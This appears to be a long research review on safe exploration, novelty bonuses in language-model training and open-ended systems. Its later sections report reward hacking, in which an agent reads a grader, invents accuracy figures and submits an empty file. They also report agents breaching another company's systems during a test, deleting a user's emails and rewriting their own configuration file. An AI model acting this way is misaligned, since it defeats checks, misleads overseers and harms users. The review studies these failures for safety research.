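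Training in simulation, the third way out, makes mistakes reversible as long as their effects stay inside the simulation. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) explicitly assume this for their method and treat safe exploration during training as outside their scope. If designers then freeze the policy and remove the bonus, the theorem no longer applies, because the agent has stopped exploring. Plaut and his co-authors reply in both papers that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations after release, where models often behave unpredictably. They argue this without measuring it, and their argument concerns agents that come across unfamiliar states by accident, not agents that seek them out.

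The worry is greater if the agent keeps learning after release, or if training has given it a lasting habit of exploring. An agent that learned to explore where every mistake was reversible may not be cautious about irreversible ones. Burda and colleagues' distillation agents had little reason to learn this caution, because their bonus continued after "game over". Cohen and colleagues compare good training to parenting. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

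### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent cannot solve the Heaven or Hell problem by itself, so each remedy relies on outside help. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which usually maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. When it would otherwise explore, it hands control to a mentor, either a person or an existing policy that its designers trust.

Mentee decides when to defer to the mentor by calculating how much information it expects to gain from watching the mentor for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn per step, the more likely it is to defer. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If its probability of deferring kept returning above some fixed level, it would gain an infinite amount, so the probability must fall to zero. In the long run, Mentee accurately predicts the results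 of the mentor's policy and earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells. Some cells gave a reward of 1 three times in four, and others were traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The comparison favours Mentee because the other agents had no mentor who knew where the traps were.

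The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, which is as safe as its mentor. Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly generalises from what it has seen. The mentor must also be available for an unknown length of time, and the full calculation is feasible only for simple sets of hypotheses.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses a trigger that takes less computation. The agent asks for help when its current state is far from those it has met before. An agent with a novelty bonus would treat the same distance as a reason to go further. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the agent's average loss per step and its rate of asking go to zero, even with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. They assume that what is right in one state is nearly right in similar states.

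This can take a very long time when a state has many features. The bound on total loss grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in a state. If we ignore constant factors, bringing the average loss per step down to a tenth takes about 10,000 steps with one dimension and 10²² steps with ten.

### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that is cautious both when it pursues reward and when it explores. The agent collects hypotheses about the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these hypotheses.

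Suppose the agent gives one hypothesis a probability of 0.80, a second 0.17 and a third 0.03. A familiar door is worth 0.5 under all three. A new door is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the other two. An agent that maximises expected reward opens the new door, which is worth 0.8 on average. An agent that is 95 per cent pessimistic keeps the first two hypotheses and takes the familiar door, because the new door's worst value under them is 0. An agent that is 75 per cent pessimistic keeps only the first hypothesis and opens the new door.

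An agent this cautious might never learn anything, so it also has a mentor. It defers when the mentor's policy looks sufficiently better than its own worst-case value, or when that worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, its reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its rate of deferring falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with high probability, the agent goes its whole lifetime without causing an event that has not happened before, though the mentor may cause one. The designers do not need to describe the event in advance, but a program of limited complexity must be able to detect it.

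The proof mirrors the one that dooms the thorough explorer. There, the agent had to allow for a world that turns into heaven after one more attempt. Here, Cohen and Hutter imagine a world that is identical to the real one until the event happens and then pays nothing for ever. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always keeps this world on its list, so the worst-case value of causing the event is zero. The probability that the agent breaks a precedent is at most

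(1 − pessimism) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability that the agent gives to the true world, and c is how probable the imagined world is relative to the true one. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.1, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a pessimism of 99.9999 per cent. Experience under the mentor's control can raise w and ease this requirement.

The agent's caution also applies to good events. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to do it. The agent can still outperform its mentor in familiar situations. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5, the agent learns to favour the better action. In general, no computer could run this agent, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as a model for practical approximations. One such approximation is to imitate the mentor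 pessimistically and use the result as a reference policy.

### Exploring within a cost budget

Constrained reinforcement learning is the most practical remedy. Designers assign a numerical penalty to unsafe outcomes, and the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total penalty below a limit. In an early version, Moldovan and Abbeel restrict exploration so that the agent remains able to return. Finding the best policy under this restriction is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They therefore search only some of the safe policies, and the agent may miss the best one. The method works with most exploration bonuses, and it explored better than classical methods in tests that included simulated Martian terrain.

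Constraints can greatly reduce an agent's return. In a simulated tutoring system, *MC-CPO* (2026) compares an agent trained only for student engagement with one that also had to respect teaching constraints. The unconstrained agent earned a return of 0.999 and violated the constraints in nearly every episode. The constrained agent earned 0.600, with almost no violations after an early learning period. This is about the theoretical return for a safe policy in this environment, so an agent could earn the other 0.4 only by violating the constraints. Filtering out bad actions after training did not reduce violations during training.

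Robots can sometimes avoid this trade-off. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a method that uses a model of the robot to keep its movements within limits. Violations stayed close to zero throughout training, and the robot ended up performing about as well as an unconstrained agent. In simulated air hockey, small violations appeared as the robot learned to move faster, because the model left out the robot's torques and low-level controller.

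Many constrained methods do worse than this while the agent is still learning. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that a main reason is that agents underestimate future costs. Their method stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds a cost near them, calculated from a pseudo-count. This turns the usual exploration bonus into a penalty, and it significantly reduced violations in their experiments. But the agent has to visit an unsafe state before the method can store it, so the method cannot prevent an irreversible first mistake.

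A limit on expected cost also permits some accidents. Wagner and colleagues point out that a common benchmark allows a cost of 25, which makes sense for wear and tear but not for collisions with people. They aim for zero cost instead. Each update to their agent must achieve a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction, but can otherwise be chosen to increase reward. They prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost in environments with finitely many states, if zero cost is achievable. This guarantee applies to the final policy, so the agent may still violate the constraint during training.

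*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does address safety during training. Its method, SOOPER, combines an exploration bonus with a fallback policy the designers already trust. The agent learns a model of its surroundings and practises in this model, where the bonus draws it to what it does not yet know. Before each action in the real environment, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the fallback. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the agent carries on when the estimate is 5, but the fallback takes over at once when the estimate is 7.

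Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its expected-cost budget in every training episode. They report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than rival methods in simulation, and they also tested it on real hardware. The proof requires a fallback policy that is safe under every model the designers consider plausible, known limits on how sharply the environment can change from one state to the next, and accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty. These requirements are hardest to meet for untested states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, concludes that constrained policies may still propose unsafe actions, so they need a separate check on their actions while they run.

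Similar guarantees now exist for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains language models and other systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds to the training objective a barrier term that grows steeply as the policy approaches a limit. With high probability, this keeps the policy and the variations it tries within the constraints throughout training. As with every method that relies on a cost budget, the guarantee covers only the harms that the constraints measure.

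## Are language models and open-ended agents trained to seek novelty?

Guarantees about safe exploration matter for language models only if something in their training makes them explore. The standard training method in 2025 and 2026 does not reward novelty. Several research groups have added a novelty reward, mostly to improve scores on mathematics problems. Open-ended agents, by contrast, are designed to produce new things.

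### Sampling from the model's own randomness

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the terms used for the maze, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token.

For mathematics and programming, developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the final answer and pays 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the most common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model draws a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

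advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, just as the agent in the maze learns nothing before its first success.

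The only exploration here comes from the random sampling of tokens. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that chance is only 0.16 per cent. The method works as well as it does because the model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it starts with an approximate policy, which is one of Whitehead's remedies for sparse reward.

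Training of this kind tends to make a model's answers less varied. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained two open models with seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics problems. They gave each model in training and its original version the same number of attempts at the training questions. The models in training solved questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer than the originals. They also tried fewer different answers to the questions they had not yet solved. GRPO gives no signal on those questions, so the loss of variety must have spread from the questions the models had solved.

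Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose an original model solves each of ten problems 5 per cent of the time, while a trained one always solves six and never solves the other four. With one attempt, the trained model scores 60 per cent and the original scores 5. With 100 attempts, the original model reaches 99 per cent and the trained one is still at 60. *OrderGrad* (2026) cites several studies of this pattern, which suggest that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies reasoning the original model could already do.

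Designers can encourage variety without rewarding novelty. In *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) find the points in an answer where the model is most uncertain and draw extra continuations from there. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) train for the best of K answers instead of the average one, so an answer earns credit only for improving on the best of K − 1 others. With K at 8, a correct answer earns 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, before adjustments if the model solves the problem half the time, and 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, if it solves the problem only 5 per cent of the time. Rare successes therefore count for more, but a wrong answer earns nothing for being unusual. Takashiro and colleagues acknowledge that exploration bonuses can work, but say that balancing them against the task reward takes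 careful tuning.

### A bonus for surprising answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count how often a model had used each line of reasoning. They turned every answer into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells. Most answers landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts were little help in identifying new answers.

They replaced the counts with two curiosity rewards. The first is based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. For an answer of T tokens it is

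B = −(1/T) × Σ ln π(token | question and earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. If the model gave each token a probability of 0.9, B is about 0.11. If it gave each token a probability of 0.5, B is about 0.69.

An uncapped bonus of this kind would invite a version of the noisy-TV problem, because a string of random words is highly improbable and would earn a great deal. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the bonus to a fraction of the task reward r:

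total reward = r + κ × min(|r|/c, α × B)

Here c sets the cap and α scales the perplexity. Suppose κ and α are 1 and c is 2. A correct answer worth 1 point then earns 1.11 in total if it is unsurprising and 1.5 if it is surprising. If wrong answers have a reward of −1, an unsurprising mistake gets −0.89 and a surprising one gets −0.5. A string of random words also gets −0.5, however improbable it is, so the model cannot get a positive reward for a wrong answer by making it less probable. If wrong answers have a reward of 0, the cap is also 0 and they earn no bonus.

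An entropy bonus doesn't have this effect on confident mistakes, because it depends on how the model spread its probabilities across tokens, not on which token it chose.

The second curiosity reward uses disagreement, as the ensembles of forward models did. Some training methods include a critic, a network that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, trained each on a different part of the data, and used the standard deviation of the outputs as the bonus. They prove that, in a simplified linear setting, this bonus estimates the same quantity as a pseudo-count bonus.

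The perplexity bonus raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. The other bonus raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6 per cent when its critic had 16 outputs, but barely changed it when the critic had two.

The perplexity bonus helped only if its weight κ fell during training. With a constant κ, the average stayed at 48.2, the same as without a bonus. The best schedule kept κ high early in training and then removed the bonus abruptly. More gradual declines gave averages of 48.7 and 49.7.

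The critic's outputs disagreed more on two sets of test questions than on the training questions, and one of those sets covered a different domain from the training data. This kind of curiosity signal is therefore somewhat higher where training data are sparse, which is also where a safeguard trained on similar data would have the fewest examples to learn from. But the model earned the bonus only on training questions, so nothing in this experiment rewarded it for seeking out the unfamiliar domain.

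### A bonus for unusual internal states

While a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average these lists over an answer and compress the result to 512 numbers, written h. Their bonus compares h with the lists for the other answers in its group:

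bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The matrix Σ records how much the group's answers have in common in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and λ (lambda) is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The bonus is called elliptical because answers with equal bonuses lie on an ellipse.

Suppose h has only two numbers and λ is 1. Seven of eight answers use algebra and have h = (1, 0), while the eighth uses geometry and has h = (0, 1). Σ then has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each algebraic answer gets a bonus of 1/8, and the geometric answer gets 1/2. This works like a count-based bonus that treats similar answers as partly the same, though it shrinks roughly as 1/N instead of 1/√N. The total reward is the reward for correctness plus κ times the bonus.

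In training, this bonus measures novelty only within the current group. If the next group again contains seven algebraic answers and one geometric one, the geometric answer again receives 1/2, even if the model has written thousands like it. The bonus therefore rewards lasting variety and does not shrink just because training continues.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the bonus and compared it with ordinary GRPO on a set of difficult competition problems from 2024. With 80 attempts per problem, the bonus-trained model did as well as the GRPO model did with 256. Across three sets of problems, it needed between about a thirteenth and a third as many attempts. A rival method that favours unlikely correct answers did slightly better on the competition problems up to about 64 attempts and worse beyond that.

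The same measure is useful without any further training. Tuyls and colleagues had a model write a large pool of answers, then used it to pick a varied selection to check. Based on the checking efficiency they report for a 14-billion-parameter model, this cut the number of checks needed to find a correct answer by more than half on most tasks. The selection step favors varied answers, but the model that wrote them was not rewarded for variety.

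### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues found a simpler way to count. There are far too many possible lines of reasoning to keep track of, but a model gives only a limited number of different final answers to a mathematics question, fewer than 50 on average in their samples. The bonus for giving answer a to question x is

b(x, a) = min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question during training. The objective adds κ times this bonus, alongside a KL penalty for departing from the original model. A model could collect the bonus by reasoning as before and then writing down an arbitrary new number. To prevent this, Song and colleagues let the training update change the reasoning but not the probabilities of the final answer's tokens.

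The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve their scores on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it sent the models back to wrong answers too often. The square-root rule suits uncertain rewards, but a given mathematics answer is either always right or always wrong, so one try is enough to find out which.

They fix this by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns +0.5 after one appearance, 0 after four and −0.25 after sixteen. The bonus then discourages repeating familiar answers as well as encouraging new ones. They switch it off when every answer in a group is correct, because it would otherwise penalise correct answers. Another version penalises repeated answers within a group. Both versions did better than ordinary GRPO on nearly all measures, averaged over three runs with each of two models.

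Some rewards described as exploration rewards do not measure novelty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes rewards for the length of an answer, or for its creativity and effort as judged by another language model. These can encourage a model to try longer lines of reasoning, but a model could earn the same reward repeatedly for familiar reasoning. The paper balances these rewards against correctness because otherwise a model could learn to maximise the exploration reward instead of solving problems.

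### A search agent with a novelty bonus

An agent that uses tools can reach more states than a model answering mathematics questions, which does nothing dangerous by trying a new answer. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. Some questions, such as the nationality of a particular film's director, needed two searches because the first result determined what to search for next.

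In one version, the agent earned an extra 0.1 if it had retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved. The researchers then counted how many of 100 two-step questions each agent could answer at least once in 64 attempts:

| Agent | Training steps | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 77 |
| Task reward only | 850 | 78 |
| Task reward only | 1,000 | 81 |
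| Task reward and novelty bonus | 700 | 78 |

The bonus gave no clear gain. The agent trained with the bonus solved four new questions but failed three that the original model had solved. A memory conflict on the shared computers stopped this run at step 700, so its score is not comparable with the score after 1,000 steps. The run without a bonus had also reached only 78 at step 850. Zhai and colleagues call their result indicative, not definitive.

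The bonus appears to have had little variety to add. The original model already produced about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question, and training on the task reward alone raised this to about 45. An agent trained to imitate expert searches produced only about 15. The agents also had only ten paragraphs to search for each question, so the result is weak evidence about how an agent with access to the internet or a company's files would behave.

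### What the laboratories have disclosed

Companies study these bonuses. Song's team includes researchers at Meta, Dai's includes researchers at Tencent, and most of Tuyls's co-authors work at Microsoft. Their training experiments used open models with four to eight billion parameters and do not show that any company used such a bonus in a commercial product.

The leading laboratories' disclosures are less specific. Thaman (2026) notes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that OpenAI has documented training its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, but this leaves open what the reward contained. Song and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 models as evidence that rewarding only the final answer's correctness can work remarkably well. DeepSeek's disclosed method needs no novelty bonus. This evidence does not settle whether novelty was part of the reward for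 the most capable commercial models of 2026.

### Does the drive outlast the bonus?

Even if a company trained a model with a novelty bonus, the model might not keep seeking novelty afterward. The simplest reason is that the bonus normally ends with training, as it does for game-playing agents. Dai and colleagues got their best results by removing the bonus before training ended, so the last updates rewarded only correct answers. Their critic's disagreement also declined steadily during training.

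Song and colleagues train a model using counts that are not part of its input, so it can't learn to check them before it answers. They distinguish exploration during training from exploration by the finished model. A model can try many different answers over the whole of training and still give much the same answer every time once it is finished. Penalising repeated answers within a group does more to keep the finished model's answers varied.

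A novelty bonus can still affect a model after the bonus is removed, because training changes the weights and removing the bonus does not change them back. When Tuyls and colleagues tested their model without any bonus, it still found correct answers in fewer attempts than the GRPO model. Its answers were also much less likely under the original model.

What survived there need not be a drive towards novelty, which would require the model to recognise what is familiar and choose something else. The model makes each of the 80 or 256 attempts without seeing the others. Choosing more evenly among algebra, geometry and trial and error would make the attempts more varied even if the model never avoided what it had already tried.

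Language-model agents can tell what they have already tried within an episode, because their earlier actions stay in the text they read. If designers rewarded an agent in every episode for opening folders not yet mentioned in that text, it could learn a lasting habit of seeking new folders, like the maze agent whose visit counts restart each episode. Zhai and colleagues' bonus was less suited to teaching this habit, because it compared each attempt with others that the agent could not see.

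Ordinary task rewards can also teach a model to explore within an episode, as in the labyrinths, but only while searching helps with the task. *OrderGrad* mentions research that trains models for "in-context exploration", in which a model tries several approaches within one answer. To distinguish exploring for novelty from exploring to complete a task, an experimenter could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a novelty bonus and one without, and freeze both. The experimenter would then give the frozen models tasks that don't require opening certain extra folders.

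If the bonus left a drive to seek novelty, the model trained with it should open the useless folders more often than a model trained without it. It should also prefer folders it has not yet opened in that session. Otherwise, it may just be acting more randomly. Song, Dai, Tuyls and Zhai and their colleagues report results on accuracy and variety, but do not make this comparison.

### Looking for shortcuts without a novelty bonus

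An agent that opens unexpected files may be seeking a better score rather than novelty. Thaman built a benchmark of multi-step tasks, such as searching service logs or training a small prediction model, in which an agent could do the work or exploit a flaw in the set-up. The instructions did not mention monitoring or evaluation. He tested 13 models, all released before 2026, and recorded how often each used an exploit.

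DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks. The two models share an architecture and initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero's applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, but it is still observational, because the two models differ in all of their later training, not only in whether it included reinforcement learning. Thaman does not claim that a novelty bonus caused the difference, and a reward for correct results is enough to explain why a model might learn to look for shortcuts.

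In one of R1-Zero's exploits, the agent was asked to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its submission and worked out that the program never loaded the model. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file in place of the model. Reading the checking program was exploration in the ordinary sense, and the task did not require it. But the agent's written reasoning described the shortcut as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time and showed no sign of interest in the program for its own sake.

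Thaman also removed some opportunities for exploits, for example by blocking access to files that contained the answers. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of about 88 per cent, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. One would expect this result if the agents were reward hacking. Agents drawn to unfamiliar files could still have explored others, though the benchmark did not measure whether they did.

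OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Seeking information to achieve a goal does not show that the agents valued new information for its own sake.

### Systems designed to keep producing novelty

An open-ended agent keeps searching for novelty while it is in use, so there is little question of whether the drive outlasts training. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt Hughes and colleagues' (2024) definition of an open-ended system as one that keeps producing artefacts that are both novel and learnable to an observer. An artefact can be a design, a computer program, a scientific idea or a behaviour.

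The definition uses the observer's prediction error. Let M_t be what the observer knows after studying everything the system had produced by time t, and let L(M_t, A) be the observer's expected error in predicting an artefact A. The system is novel if, for every pair of times t < t′, there is a later time t* such that

L(M_t, A_t′) < L(M_t, A_t*)

An observer who stops learning at time t will therefore always meet later artefacts that are harder to predict. The system is learnable if, for all times t < t′ < t*,

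L(M_t, A_t*) > L(M_t′, A_t*)

so that studying a longer history always improves the prediction.

Suppose an observer studies only a system's first ten inventions. The observer's error in predicting the twentieth invention is 3, and the error for the fiftieth is 5, so the inventions are becoming more novel. A second observer, who has studied forty inventions, predicts the fiftieth with an error of only 2, so there was something to learn. Television static fails the second condition, since watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict it. The lamp that switches at every visit never becomes harder to predict, so it fails the first.

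An open-ended system's novelty is relative to an observer, whereas an exploration bonus measures novelty against the agent's own experience. If the observer is the team that tested the system for safety, the team's knowledge of it stops at the last test, and the system will by definition go on to produce things that are harder for the team to predict. These are not always untested states in the full sense, but they should overlap with untested states more than what an agent finds by seeking only what is new to itself.

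Sheth and colleagues base their safety argument on this gap. They define the estimated risk of an artefact as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows at the time of a test. An artefact passes if that risk is below a threshold, but later artefacts may exceed the threshold, so one pass does not show that they will pass too. They also argue that if a system has no fixed goal, its designers have no target to correct it towards, and rules that suited its early behaviour may not fit what it does later. Its values can also drift, and parts that are each acceptable may behave badly together. When something goes wrong, a long chain of small changes makes the cause hard to trace.

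Reported incidents with agents built on OpenClaw, a system that lets a language model act on a person's computer, illustrate the argument. One agent was told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the program shortened the stored text and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. Another agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to the agent's configuration file. Its user noticed the change in its behaviour only after two weeks.

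The second incident illustrates the argument better than the first, because the system changed the instructions meant to guide it. Neither incident shows a system seeking novelty. Sheth and colleagues present the incidents as early signs of a wider problem, and say that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely used.

A weakness in the argument is that an artefact can be hard to predict but harmless. A program that composes ever stranger chess problems could keep producing novel, learnable output forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues note that their condition for a failure of alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. It also requires an assumption about which artefacts are bad and whether the system can reach them.

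The definition also gives some grounds for optimism, since an overseer who keeps learning will predict later artefacts better than one who stops. Whether oversight can keep up depends on how fast the overseer learns compared with how fast the system changes. If people need a week to understand an invention and the system produces a hundred a day, being able to understand each one won't help them much.

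Sheth and colleagues list three other objections without answering them in any detail. The objections are that too much caution could stop progress in the field, that current systems may be too weak to do serious harm, and that safety measures may be futile if open-ended systems can't be controlled at all. The second is the easiest to test, because it depends on the tools and permissions each system has. The third, if true, would be a reason not to deploy such systems rather than to deploy them without safety measures.

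In many open-ended systems, a language model proposes new artefacts and a surrounding program selects those interesting enough to keep. If the program does not retrain the model, the search for novelty stops when someone switches the program off. If it trains the model on the artefacts it keeps, the model may learn some of the preference for novelty, which could then persist without the program.

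Sheth and colleagues propose remedies that include human oversight, limits on how complex an artefact may be, and a penalty for novelty beyond a set distance from past behaviour. The effect of a distance limit depends on which past behaviour it is measured from. A limit of 1 unit from the system's original behaviour keeps the system close to what its designers tested, but the system may run out of new things to produce. If the limit is measured from the most recent behaviour instead, a hundred 1-unit steps in the same direction are all permitted and take the system 100 units from where it started.

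## What happens when a novelty bonus meets a KL penalty?

A KL penalty lowers a language model's reward for departing from the reference policy, while a novelty bonus raises it for producing something rare. If "rare" means rare under the reference policy, the bonus rewards the same departures that the penalty discourages, and the outcome depends on the sizes of κ and β.

### The policy that training aims for

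Take a single prompt, and let y stand for any possible response to it. The response earns a task reward r(y) and a bonus b(y). Training adjusts the policy π to maximise

Σ π(y) × [r(y) + κ b(y)] − β Σ π(y) × ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all responses and the second sum is the KL divergence. At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot raise the total. The gain from a little extra probability must therefore be the same for every response:

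r(y) + κ b(y) − β ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β = constant

Solving this for π(y) gives the best policy, π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp[(r(y) + κ b(y))/β] / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation assumes the bonus for each response stays fixed while the policy changes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same form for a reward with no separate bonus.

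Training multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward and bonus. One extra point of reward multiplies it by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when the KL weight β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the best policy solves it 0.27 per cent of the time with β at 1 and 96 per cent with β at 0.1. A small KL weight therefore permits very large changes.

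If the reference model gives a response a probability of exactly zero, that probability stays at zero however large the bonus. This rarely offers protection in practice, because language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability.

### Three responses

Suppose three responses earn the same task reward, and the reference policy writes them with probabilities of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. Let the bonus be each response's surprisal under the reference policy, b = −ln π_ref, which comes to 0.11, 2.31 and 6.91. The equal rewards cancel, and the formula becomes

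π* ∝ π_ref^(1 − κ/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The results below come from this invented example, not from an experiment:

| κ/β | Common response | Uncommon response | Rare response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 73.3% | 24.3% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1.5 | 2.9% | 8.9% | 88.2% |

When κ/β is below 1, the rare response becomes more likely, but the order stays the same. At 1, the bonus and the penalty cancel, and the reference policy has no effect on the trained policy. Above 1, the order reverses, and the trained policy favors the responses that are least likely under the reference policy. Multiplying both κ and β by ten changes nothing here, so we can't judge how well the KL penalty restrains the bonus from its size alone.

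A ratio below 1 is not automatically safe either. Suppose that instead of one rare response with probability 0.001, there are 1,000 with probability 0.000001 each. With κ/β at 0.5, their combined probability rises to 44 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for the single response. A language model can write an enormous number of improbable texts, most of them nonsense, so keeping them out depends largely on the task reward.

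The task reward can do this only where it gives responses different scores. Suppose the common response is correct and earns 1 point, while the rare one is wrong and earns 0. The rare response overtakes the common one only if κ exceeds β by more than about 0.15. With β at 0.1 and κ at 0.15, the ratio κ/β is still 1.5, but the rare response is now about 730 times less likely than the common one. If both responses give the correct answer, but the rare one got it by exploiting a flaw in the test, a reward that checks only the final answer gives both the same score, and the table applies.

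The result also depends on whose surprisal earns the bonus. Dai and colleagues used surprisal under the current policy, with a cap. Without the cap, and counted over whole responses, such a bonus averages out to the policy's entropy, and the best policy becomes

π* ∝ π_ref^(β/(β + κ)) × exp[r/(β + κ)]

The exponent on π_ref is now always positive, so equally rewarded responses keep the order of probability they had under the reference policy. With κ/β at 1.5, the rare response's probability reaches only 4.4 per cent, and no value of κ/β can raise it above one third. This bonus shrinks as the policy makes a response more likely, whereas a bonus for surprisal under a frozen reference never fades. A count-based bonus fades too, and once it has gone, the optimal policy is the same as it would be with only the task reward and the KL penalty.

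### A bonus can be hidden in the reference

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, keep the KL penalty but multiply the reference probability of each response by a guide function q, so the penalty pulls the policy towards the product instead. They show that this is equivalent to keeping the ordinary penalty and adding a bonus of β ln q. Conversely, any bonus κb is equivalent to a guide function of exp(κb/β). In the three-response example with κ/β at 1.5, the altered reference itself favours the rare response. A developer could therefore accurately report using a KL penalty even though that penalty pulls the policy towards rare responses.

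Lee and colleagues use this more gently. Their best guide function raises the reference probability at points where the current model is unsure which token should come next, and they hold it fixed during each update. They trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model and averaged its scores over three sets of problems:

| Training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
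| None (starting model) | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with the ordinary KL penalty | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with the uncertainty-based guide | 28.4% | 72.9% |
| GRPO with a surprisal-based guide | 25.2% | 71.8% |

The model trained without a penalty earned more reward in training but scored worse on the tests, which Lee and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Most of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, which was often several percentage points on a single set of problems. Proof by contradiction, a rare method for this model, appeared in 0.8 per cent of correct solutions after ordinary GRPO and 3.3 per cent with the uncertainty-based guide. Lee and colleagues identified the method by keyword search, so the figures are rough, but the guide does seem to have made it more common. The surprisal-based guide did less well, perhaps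 because surprisal mostly picks out unusual wording.

### A bonus that cancels itself out

Some exploration bonuses have no effect under a KL penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. The policy then trains on those scores with a KL penalty. In the online version, the updated policy generates new responses for people to compare, and the cycle repeats.

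One class of methods adds the bonus while the reward model is training. The reward model is trained both to fit the comparisons and to maximise the highest expected score, after the KL penalty, that any policy could reach. The designers hoped this would raise the scores of responses that nobody had compared yet, and so draw the policy towards them.

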